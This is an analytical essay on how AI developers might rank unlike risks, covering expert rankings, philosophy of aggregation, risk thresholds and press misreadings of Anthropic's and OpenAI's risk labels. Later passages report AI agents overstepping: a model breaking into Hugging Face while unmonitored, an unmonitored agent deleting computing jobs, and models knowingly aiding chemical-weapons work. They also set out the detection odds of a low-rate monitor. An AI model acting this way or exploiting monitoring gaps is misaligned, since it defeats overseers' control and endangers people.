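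The team tested it on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to pupils at an imaginary middle school. The managers ordered the risks by overall judgment and also gave weights to the attributes, from which the researchers calculated a second order. The two orders agreed reasonably well, for individuals and for groups. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about how much the attributes mattered.

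This suggests that arguments about weights need not make a ranking impossible. But the risks to a school are fairly familiar, so people can judge them from experience. The match between the two procedures shows that people were consistent, but not that they were right. A group could be just as consistent about AI risks while sharing the same mistaken picture of them.

The US Department of Homeland Security's ranking of cross-border threats is a closer parallel to AI. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes how the department used an extended version of the method to compare terrorism, smuggling, illegal immigration, diseases and pests. These threats differ enormously in likelihood and size, and some involve opponents who adapt, as users of AI models may.

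The UK government compares an even wider set of dangers, both malicious and accidental, in its National Risk Register. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the method used in the editions of that period. Officials wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and placed it in one of five likelihood bands and one of five impact bands. The likelihood bands ran from below 0.2% to above 25%, with each boundary five times the previous one, but the impact scale was only ordinal.

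A reader could therefore see that one scenario was about five times as likely as another, but not whether a step up in impact outweighed a step down in likelihood. Using worst cases does at least allow every risk to be compared on a similar basis.

### Expert rankings of AI risks

No AI developer appears to have published a ranking of its risks with explicit criteria and swing weights. Anthropic lists dimensions of harm but gives them no weights, while NVIDIA has a fixed formula that leaves out the number of victims. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that the field has made comparatively little use of established methods of risk analysis.

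An expert panel has come closer to ranking risks with explicit criteria and weights. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers each time. In late 2025, a panel of 272 specialists rated 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

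The panel expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safety measures in place, they still put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm as well as inequality and unemployment.

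These figures depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic. The study's examples are more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the two are equally bad, a death is worth $100,000, compared with $20 million under the thresholds in OpenAI's governance framework. An economic loss can therefore qualify as catastrophic while doing far less harm than a million deaths. This may partly explain why so many risks passed 10%, and why unemployment appears alongside weapons.

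MIT FutureTech didn't ask experts for swing weights in *Severity × Likelihood*, but one of the study's charts combines the severity levels by numbering them from 1 to 5 and averaging them into an "expected severity". In the study's example, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic scores 2.55. The average treats the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic.

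Suppose negligible harm scores 1 for severity, substantial harm 3 and catastrophe 5. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm has an expected severity of 3. It ranks above a risk with a 70% chance of negligible harm and a 30% chance of catastrophe, which has an expected severity of 2.2. But if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, with negligible harm counting as 1 unit, the first risk has an expected harm of 100 units and the second about 3,000, so the second ranks higher.

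The chart partly makes up for this by also plotting the chance of substantial harm or worse, although that measure counts a substantial harm and a catastrophe equally. The experts' original answers are more useful than either summary because a reader who decides how much worse each level of harm is than the last could use those weights to rank the risks by expected harm, then change the weights to see which risks move.

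## Whether unlike harms can be ranked, and whether developers should try

Weights can turn a table of unlike harms into a ranking only if it makes sense to compare the harms. People who say that an insult and a killing can't be compared may mean that no unit measures both, that nobody knows how likely the killing is, or that reasonable people would weigh the two differently. Better evidence can narrow the estimate of how likely the killing is, but it can't establish how many insults are as bad as one death. Two people who agree on every probability may each rank all the harms and still rank them differently.

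All three problems arise in a hypothetical case. One model insults 100 million people. Another insults nobody but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an attack that kills a million people. The developer has time to fix only one of them. The attack's expected toll is one death, so by expected harm the insults are worse if together they outweigh one death. At $20 million a death, the rate implied by OpenAI's governance framework, they do if avoiding each insult is worth more than 20 cents. Many people would pay that much to avoid an insult, but many of them would still find it grotesque to fix the insults first.

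### Harms with no common unit

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. She recommends calling two values incommensurable if no scale with units, such as degrees or metres, measures both. Two things are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive comparison holds between them.

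Incommensurable harms can still be ranked. Most people would say that losing a child is worse than losing an umbrella, without having a unit for either. Chang cites Derek Parfit's suggestion that some values can be measured only imprecisely, so someone might believe that a death is between 10 million and 10 billion times as bad as an insult and decline to be more specific.

Every comparison must also be made in some respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty even though one is worth more money. In the invented case, the insults affect more people, while the attack would do more permanent damage. That doesn't make them incomparable overall, but a developer that calls one "worse" needs to say in what respect.

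The respect in which two things are compared matters even when one of them is a human life. Chang gives the example of an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. The doctor hasn't misjudged the value of life, because a good life involves a balance of values. Similarly, a company can spend money on reducing hateful content while some weapons risk remains without implying that insults matter more than deaths.

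### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument for real incomparability starts from two options that seem impossible to order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The argument also works for harms, such as a harassment campaign that drives 1,000 people out of their jobs and a fraud that takes the life savings of 500.

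1. Neither the campaign nor the fraud is worse than the other.
2. A campaign that drives out 999 people is less bad than one that drives out 1,000.
3. The campaign against 999 people is still not less bad than the fraud.
4. The original campaign and the fraud are therefore not equally bad either. If they were, anything less bad than the campaign would also be less bad than the fraud.

One objection is that people mistake their own ignorance for incomparability. Perhaps the fraud is worse, and anyone who knew what the victims went through would recognize that. Other philosophers attribute the apparent incomparability to vagueness. "Worse" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that the fraud is worse. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument can't establish strict incomparability because it doesn't distinguish incomparability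 from this kind of indeterminacy.

Chang accepts that neither option is better and they aren't equal, but thinks they may still be comparable through a fourth relation, "parity". Her argument can be applied here by shrinking the fraud in small steps until it takes $10 from one person. That tiny fraud is clearly less bad than the harassment campaign, so the two are comparable. If one small step can't make a comparable pair incomparable, the original fraud must be comparable with the campaign too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. If "comparable" is vague, small steps can lead to a false conclusion, and if it is precise, the argument either assumes its conclusion or persuades nobody who doubts it.

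If two harms are hard to rank because too little is known about them, more research on victims could help. If the cause is vagueness, parity or incomparability, research may not make them easier to rank, and the developer still has to choose. On one theory of rational choice, it can pick any option that isn't worse than another. On a stricter theory, a choice is justified only if it is at least as good as every alternative, so no choice between incomparable options is justified.

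*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) considers a choice between preventing a death and preventing a large number of headaches. If the two harms are incomparable, either both choices are permissible or neither is, depending on the moral theory. Incomparability therefore can't explain why a developer treats weapons more strictly than insults. A developer that gives weapons priority because they are graver is comparing the harms, even if it has no common unit for measuring them.

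Picking freely between such options can also go wrong over time. A developer might move a team from a harassment project to a fraud project, then to a harassment project slightly worse than the first. Each move might look acceptable at the time, but the developer would end up with a worse version of what it had at the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Broome's answer is that choosing the fraud project over the first harassment project commits the developer to choosing it over any worse one, unless the developer openly repudiates its earlier choice. Companies could follow this advice fairly easily by recording why they ranked two projects as they did.

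### Whether enough insults can outweigh a death

People who think an insult and a death are comparable may still doubt that any number of insults could be worse than a death. Norcross uses a chain of comparisons to argue that enough small harms can be. Some number of mutilations is worse than one death, some larger number of lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some finite number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

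Someone who rejects this conclusion must break the chain or deny that "worse than" is transitive. Breaking the chain at the top means believing that one death is worse than severe mutilation for everyone in the universe. Norcross also points out that most people accept higher speed limits, which bring convenience to many and death to a few. He considers several ways the cases might differ, including that nobody can identify the victims in advance and that drivers accept the danger. He finds none of them adequate, partly because the victims include children and people who never went near the road but were killed by air pollution.

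The argument also applies to insults if a nasty insult is about as bad as a mild headache. But it shows only that some number of insults outweighs a death, and that number could be far above 100 million.

In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) thinks most people would prefer one death to five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five on average. If they would also prefer those risks to five million day-long headaches, he argues, they should prefer one death to the headaches. His example is close to the invented case, except that there the people at risk of death may not be the people spared the insults.

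T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, resists adding harms across people. Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that an act is permissible only if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A natural reading of this test compares the strongest complaint that any individual on each side could make. In Scanlon's best-known example, a man is receiving extremely painful shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. The rescuers shouldn't wait, because each of the millions of viewers would have only a small complaint. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubts that the example appeals to a common moral conviction.

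The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), he defends the common judgment that it is better to save many people from being permanently bedridden than to save one from death, but better to save one from death than any number from a very minor harm. On his view, each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and, as *On Limited Aggregation* sets out, the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, and the rescuer adds up the claims that count. This approach remains influential, and Mann (2026) develops and defends it as "the Relevance View".

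### What the three views imply about the invented case

Scanlon and Voorhoeve would both prevent a certain death rather than insults. Their views are much harder to apply when the chance of death is one in a million. One approach is to weight each person's complaint by the chance of harm, and the result then depends on who is in danger.

Suppose avoiding an insult is worth $1, avoiding a death is worth $20 million, and an attack has an expected toll of one death. If the attack threatens a particular million people, each faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is worth $20 to avoid. If the victims could be anyone among 8 billion people, each person's chance is one in 8 billion, which is worth a quarter of a cent to avoid.

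| Approach | Fix first if a particular million people are at risk | Fix first if anyone in the world could be a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all expected harm (Norcross) | Insults | Insults |
| Compare the strongest individual complaints (Scanlon) | Attack | Insults |
| Add up only the claims that count (Voorhoeve) | Insults if a $1 claim counts beside a $20 one; otherwise the attack | Insults |

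Here, Scanlon's approach puts insults first when enough people share the danger, even though it seems to guard against letting small harms outweigh grave ones. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, finds a related problem in preventing catastrophes that might harm future people, each of whom has only a weak complaint because their stake is so uncertain.

Reducing complaints in this way has implausible results in other cases. In Steuwer's example, a government must choose between a hazard that will take a particular man's leg and one that will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. Each Californian's risk is tiny, so each complaint seems trivial beside the loss of a leg, although somebody is certain to die. One repair is to consider the complaint of "whoever turns out worst off", who is certain to die. In the invented case, that person would have a one-in-a-million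 chance of dying wherever the victims came from, so the attack would come first in both columns for Scanlon. At $1 an insult, the strongest complaint about the attack rises from a quarter of a cent to $20.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, asks whether to save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will die. The expected toll among the New Yorkers is 800 deaths, but on the standard versions of limited aggregation their small risks don't count against certain deaths. Francis argues that they should count, and that it is better to protect the New Yorkers. This argument helps to rank catastrophes against other deadly risks, but it doesn't directly settle whether an insult counts against a very small chance of death. If no number of insults could count against such a chance, a developer would have to fix a one-in-a-trillion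 risk of death before addressing a huge volume of abuse, which seems excessive.

Limited aggregation can also make it impossible to rank harms consistently. Enough bedridden people can outweigh a death, and enough people with some lesser injury can outweigh the bedridden people. But if the injury is minor enough, no number of people with it can outweigh the death. Each judgment may be reasonable, but together they form a cycle in which no outcome is the worst. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve hasn't solved the problems this causes. A developer that accepted Voorhoeve's view could compare two risks at a time but might be unable to put all of its risks in order.

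### Putting every risk on one scale

A developer could still estimate the expected harm from each risk and rank the results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines a similar policy, in which companies or regulators set limits on the likelihood of a given amount of harm. A limit stated in deaths or dollars can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer that sets capability thresholds without such a limit may unintentionally accept far more danger in one domain than another, and spend too little on the more dangerous one.

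Other industries use numerical limits. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, but now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An operator can therefore run a little more risk from debris if it runs less from toxic gas. This is possible only because the hazards are measured in the same unit.

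Koessler and colleagues didn't think estimates of AI risk were reliable enough in 2024 to decide releases. They recommended using risk limits to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on those thresholds. They were concerned about the lack of data and worried that companies would produce artificially low estimates. To partly address the second problem, they suggested that separate assessors estimate each stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring an agent and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

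*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers set an explicit limit on probability times severity. Where severity is hard to measure, a company could instead limit the probability of a described event, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. To connect cyber tests to real harm, the paper suggests that a panel of experts identify the tasks a model must master to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company. Success on those tasks would then correspond to an estimated increase in risk, which an ordinary test score does not.

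The results can span a wide range. Anthropic's range for novel weapons, assuming ten attackers, is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If an attack would kill 10 million people, the expected toll is between 500 and 200,000 deaths per decade. A risk with an expected toll of 300 deaths over the same decade would rank below novel weapons throughout that range, while one with a toll of 5,000 could rank above or below them.

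The combined range is wide partly because it assumes that all three estimates could be at their low ends together, or all at their high ends. Anthropic's figures for attempts, success and use span factors of 10, 10 and 4, which multiply to 400. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a range with the same confidence would span a factor of roughly 35. But the errors probably aren't independent because, as Mowshowitz noted, states that expect to succeed are more likely to try.

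The best case for a single scale holds even if the estimates are rough. Campos and colleagues observe that developers already set a tolerance for risk when they choose safeguards, but that most outsiders can't tell what it is. A rough figure at least gives critics something to correct. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 is still informative if it shows that a risk on which a company spent almost nothing is a million times larger than another.

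The scale is much less convincing for everyday harms such as insults. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but warn against neglecting discrimination, disinformation and social disruption. If a developer counted only the easily measured harms, it would give insults a value of zero. To include them, it would have to choose how many insults equal a death, and a single ranking would not show that choice.

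### Separate gates and no ranking

A developer could instead set a limit for each risk without comparing them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works roughly like this for its tracked areas, and the approach has strengths. The company doesn't need to know whether a pandemic would be worse than the collapse of a power grid to decide that it will cause neither. It also can't use safety in one area to justify danger in another. On a single scale, a large fall in offensive content could offset a small increase in weapons risk, a trade many people would find unacceptable even if the total risk fell.

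Gates also suit the available evidence, because testers can often establish what a model can do with more confidence than anyone can estimate how many people it will kill. Declining to rank may be more honest if the estimates behind a ranking would be guesses.

The main objection is that a developer ranks risks anyway when it divides its staff, money and computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI said that one such decision, to introduce new monitoring, adds roughly 20% to its computing cost. Constantin reported that the monitoring samples every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If monitoring adds a fifth to the computing needed for every run, computers that could finish six unmonitored runs can finish only five monitored ones.

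OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as Sol. It had already been monitoring all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August. It also paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest run on hold. Its vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, said its requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI therefore grades its precautions by risk, whether or not it publishes the grades.

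An unstated ranking can be badly wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the model that broke into Hugging Face wasn't under this monitoring because the company had underestimated its abilities. A written comparison might not have corrected that mistake, but it would have given colleagues or outside reviewers a specific judgment to challenge.

A company's spending on each risk is a poor guide to how bad it thinks that risk is. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of 1,000 units and another has 100. If the next $1 million would reduce the larger risk by 10 units and the smaller by 50, the smaller one should get the money. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as a way to allocate resources by ranking efforts to reduce risk. That ranking can be the reverse of the ranking of the risks themselves. Some spending also addresses several risks at once. OpenAI's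 monitoring can catch hacking, sabotage and attempts to escape, so nobody can assign its whole cost to one of them.

A company with a limited budget has to compare particular reductions in harm, even if it never decides whether weapons are worse than insults in general. Suppose a team can either prevent 10 million insults a year or reduce the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 10 million, which saves 0.1 expected deaths. If it chooses to reduce the risk of an attack because that does more good, it treats a death as at least as bad as 100 million insults. If it makes the same choice because the law requires it, or because its staff know more about biology, the choice doesn't imply that judgment. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applied.

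Gates also don't help a developer set priorities once every risk has passed its gate. A developer whose biology and cybersecurity safeguards are adequate for release still has to decide where to assign its next ten researchers. If it declines to rank the risks at that point, it mostly leaves that decision unexplained.

### A partial order with published weights

A developer could publish only the comparisons that survive reasonable disagreement. It would estimate a range for each probability, choose a range of weights for unlike harms, and rank one risk above another only if it comes out worse throughout both ranges. The other pairs would stay unranked. Here is how that might look, with the invented case and a third invented risk:

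| Risk | Main uncertainty | Expected harm, in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million insults | One death is as bad as 10 million to 10 billion insults | 0.01 to 10 |
| Attack that kills a million people | The chance is 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Hospital sabotage that kills 1,000 people | The chance is 1 in 50 to 1 in 5 | 20 to 200 |

The sabotage ranks first for any values within these ranges. The insults and the attack stay unranked, but readers can see what would settle their order. Anyone who thinks one death is at least as bad as 2 billion insults would count the insults as at most 0.05 deaths, and so would rank the attack second. Further research on the attack's probability could reverse that order only if it moved the estimate outside the range.

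Some pairs of harms can be ranked even if their ranges overlap. If another model produced 60 million similar insults, the expected harm would be between 0.006 and 6 deaths. This overlaps with the range for 100 million insults, but 100 million is worse whatever weight an insult is given, because the same weight applies to both totals. A developer therefore has to compare pairs directly instead of just checking whether their ranges overlap.

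This policy handles the philosophical problems better than a single score does. It gives a rough unit to harms that have no exact one, and it can leave a pair of harms unranked if they are incomparable. People who weigh harms differently can use their own weights, as in the three-risk example of multi-criteria analysis. Anthropic has already published one part of such a system, its 50% exchange rate between sabotage and a global catastrophe.

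A company could misuse the approach by choosing ranges so wide that it never has to rank anything. Publishing the ranges would at least expose this and let a reviewer ask why the company considers an extreme value reasonable. Publication also creates a more awkward problem, because a newspaper could easily turn "one death equals 10 million to 10 billion insults" into a claim that the company measures the value of human lives in insults. But a developer that funds work on both harms is already making some trade-off between them, and publishing an embarrassing range may be better than making that trade-off where nobody can examine it.

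The partial order is also the wrong tool for stopping a dangerous release. If a model could help someone cause a pandemic, the developer shouldn't wait to work out whether that is worse than a cyberattack. Gates are better for deciding which risks are intolerable, and the developer can then use a partial order to decide which of the remaining risks to work on. Expected harm can inform both decisions, provided the developer keeps the estimates as ranges rather than single figures.

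Companies know the most about their models, but they have no special authority to decide how much weight a stranger's safety should get relative to someone else's dignity, and they profit from some of the answers. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should set them, through democratic processes, as in aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until regulators set such limits for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own and consult the public about them. If companies published the weights they give to different harms in the same way, a legislature could replace those weights without redoing the technical work.

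## What readers take from the labels

Outsiders benefit from published ratings, levels or weights only if they understand them roughly as the developer meant. Few people will open a 186-page risk report. Most will see one word from it in a headline, such as "low" or "Critical", and have to guess what kind of statement it is.

### Four messages in one word

A label can send a message about the size of a danger, the action it triggers, the state of the evidence or the developer's priorities. Anthropic's August 2026 rating of "low" for misalignment, up from "very low", could be taken in any of these ways:

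| Message | What a reader might take "low" to mean | How well that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the danger | Misaligned models will do little harm | Closest to Anthropic's definition, but the word has no figure attached |
| Action | Nothing needs to stop | Anthropic ties no particular measure to the word |
| State of the evidence | Anthropic has looked hard and found little | Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain |
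| Priorities | Misalignment matters less than other risks | All four threats had the same rating |

These messages can conflict. If Anthropic discovered that its alignment tests were unreliable, it would have good reason to raise the rating even though its models hadn't changed. If it began monitoring its models more closely, it might find more incidents while the danger was falling.

A mild label can also go with strict action. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 placed Mythos 5 in the lower of the company's two tiers of cyber risk, but Anthropic kept the model from general release because of its hacking capabilities. OpenAI's Critical level can mislead in the other direction because it sounds like an emergency, yet OpenAI released Astra at that level once it judged the safeguards sufficient.

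### Experiments on words and grids

No one appears to have published experiments on how people read system cards, safety frameworks or risk reports. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines about AI measured how worried people were, not what they understood. The closest evidence on understanding comes from studies of how people interpret climate reports and flood risks.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means at least 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and give a number for each probability word. Some saw only the sentences, some could also consult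 the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each word. People's estimates departed from the official meanings even when they had the table, but were closer when the range was in the sentence.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger study, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very unlikely" as more probable and "very likely" as less probable. Adding numerical ranges moved their estimates towards the intended values and helped them tell the terms apart. The pattern was similar in all the samples.

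If people read AI ratings in the same way, the errors could be much larger. Reading 10% as 20% doubles the probability, but reading 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 100 multiplies it by 100. The IPCC's scale would be too coarse for these risks, because its lowest step, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. Anthropic's whole range for novel weapons, at most 0.2% a year for ten potential attackers, would fall within that step.

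The remedy would also need adapting, because Anthropic's misalignment rating combines probability with harm and a percentage alone wouldn't define it. A usable version might be "low (less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an event that kills a million people)". The climate studies suggest printing such a range wherever the word appears, since a separate table is easy to ignore.

Sutherland and colleagues tested risk matrices in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. In the first, 1,426 people, representative of the UK population by age and sex, learned about two hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard grid, a grid with square cells, a "logarithmic" grid whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. Everyone answered eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones, such as which risk's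 likelihood had fallen the most. The harder questions tested whether people understood that each likelihood band was five times the one below. The researchers chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect as small as a fifth of a standard deviation.

Grids were not always better than text in the two experiments. In the second, labelling the bands with numbers that grew in the same way as the risks, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, instead of 1 to 5 helped people understand the grid. Enlarging the cells seemed to help too, but less. Expertise may only partly prevent misreadings. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of American professional ecologists in which 93% of respondents correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

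A scale of "very low", "low" and "moderate" resembles bands numbered 1, 2 and 3, because the words don't indicate that one step could mean ten times as much harm. To copy the more successful labels, a developer would first have to decide how much harm each step adds, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done.

Participants preferred reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood, and none of the redesigned grids changed that preference. Better labels can therefore correct a misunderstanding without settling how much weight severity deserves. The experiments compared one flood with another, so they provide little evidence about how people would compare hateful messages with a chemical attack.

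### The August report in the press

Outlets led their coverage of Anthropic's August report with different topics, although The Next Web wrote that most led with the misalignment rating. Axios put rising risks in its headline alongside Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *刚刚，Anthropic报告泄露Model 2，比Mythos 5更强的内部模型* (2026) both opened with the new model. Benzinga began with the acceleration of Anthropic's research. Several outlets that mentioned the rating turned it into different claims.

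The Axios headline, "Anthropic sees AI risks rising", is about the size of the danger. It is defensible because uncertainty can raise expected harm, and the article explains that Anthropic still considered the risks low. But someone who saw only the headline would probably think Anthropic had found its models to be more dangerous, when the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web wrote instead that Anthropic had raised "the number to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". There was no number, and the cybersecurity incidents were new evidence, at least about how far Anthropic could trust its own arguments.

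Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages and documents, and published the review. According to The Next Web, the review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If people with access to the evidence disagreed about whether it called for "low" or "very low", readers can hardly infer the evidence from the label.

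SiliconANGLE made a more obvious mistake. It described the risk as "Threat Model 2", covering "smaller hazards", and wrote that Anthropic had previously seen a "very low" chance of it. In the report, Anthropic lists misalignment as the first of its autonomy threats, and its argument is about catastrophic harm throughout. SiliconANGLE had turned a judgment about the expected harm from catastrophes into a statement about the chance of minor tampering. Three days later, SC Media repeated the description, crediting SiliconANGLE.

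Another account, the OECD's AI-generated *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), attributes the decision not to release Model 2 to increased concern about misalignment and cybersecurity. It appears in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which says the monitor's summaries don't represent its official views. Anthropic had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". Mowshowitz thinks the model could be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, so the summary may turn out to be partly right. Its title is wrong about cybersecurity, since Anthropic has no rating for it that it could have raised.

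The Next Web considered the misalignment rating and Model 2 less serious than the gap in the biological filters, which had led to the same change of wording for known weapons. It has a good case about how well Anthropic knows the state of its own protections, but a weaker one about which danger is larger, because the gap apparently did little harm and the change of wording doesn't show how the dangers compare.

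The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the ratings "the least interesting content in the document" and prefers the accounts of incidents, which include specific claims that someone could disprove. For example, it reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind the misalignment rating all arose in a type of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitor sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. If the monitor picks exchanges independently at that rate, it has about an 18% chance of checking at least one exchange from an incident that spans 100. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were missing.

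The Next Web also wanted outside review of the report. METR's review of the misalignment section followed in October. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that there were no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Coverage in February shows how a reassuring label can be attached to the wrong risk. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) led with a finding from Anthropic's sabotage report that Claude models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests. The same report rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", but that rating was for the risk of a model undermining the organisations that use it, rather than of people misusing a model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quoted the rating accurately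 but presented it as the overall risk associated with the model, so its readers could easily have thought that "very low" covered chemical weapons as well.

### The correction to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, contains two different ratings for misalignment risk. In the executive summary, on page 3, Anthropic wrote that "our overall assessment remains that risk is low". On page 16 and in the full assessment that begins on page 52, it rated the same risk "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. The "low" in the summary was a mistake, but Anthropic later chose the same word for misalignment in August.

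On 25 June, Anthropic changed the summary to "very low" and explained in the card's changelog that this was to match the full assessment. The wrong word had been at the front of the document for 16 days. Copies whose changelog ends at 11 June still contain it.

A careful reader could have noticed the error. The card contradicted itself, and it used the word "remains" for a "low" risk, although Anthropic had rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low" in April. At least one reader, Mowshowitz, seems to have checked, but he had worked through much of a 319-page document. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong commentary from before the correction, he wrote that he had "clarified" that the label was still "very low".

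Someone who read only the summary had little reason to doubt it. Anthropic's launch announcement also used the word "low", to describe Mythos 5's measured level of misaligned behaviour. That result came from automated behaviour tests and was not an estimate of catastrophic risk, but the shared word would have made the summary look right.

The mistake also removed a difference between unlike risks. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from both known and novel weapons "low", with various qualifications. The mistaken summary gave misalignment the same rating, when the correct one was lower. Seven weeks after correcting the summary, Anthropic deliberately raised its misalignment rating to "low".

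A second change of wording is harder to interpret. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". In the June card, it rated the risk "low but still not negligible" and cited its latest risk report, the February one, for the reasons. Anthropic had discovered the gap in its biological filters by then, so the new wording may have been deliberate, but it may also have been another slip. The changelog has no entry for the change.

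Neither "low" nor "very low" has a definition, so readers could detect the mistake only by comparing Anthropic's words with each other. If the summary had given a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the full assessment 1 in 10,000, the discrepancy would have been harder to miss, and someone could have asked which figure the evidence supported. Researchers could also run the missing experiment by giving the original and corrected versions to different groups and asking each group how likely a catastrophe is. If the answers were the same, the correction would have made no difference to what readers understood.

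### Whether to read thresholds literally

Mowshowitz takes documents like these seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model stays under the threshold but obviously poses the kind of risk it was meant to measure, he expects the company to act as if the model had crossed it.

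The Mythos 5 card fits the second prediction well. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, though less clearly than earlier models had, and restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology anyway. The evidence for the first prediction is more ambiguous. According to The Next Web, the novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such actors significant help but don't meet the new definition. The new wording may describe the danger better, but anyone who had relied on the old wording could reasonably have expected Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed.

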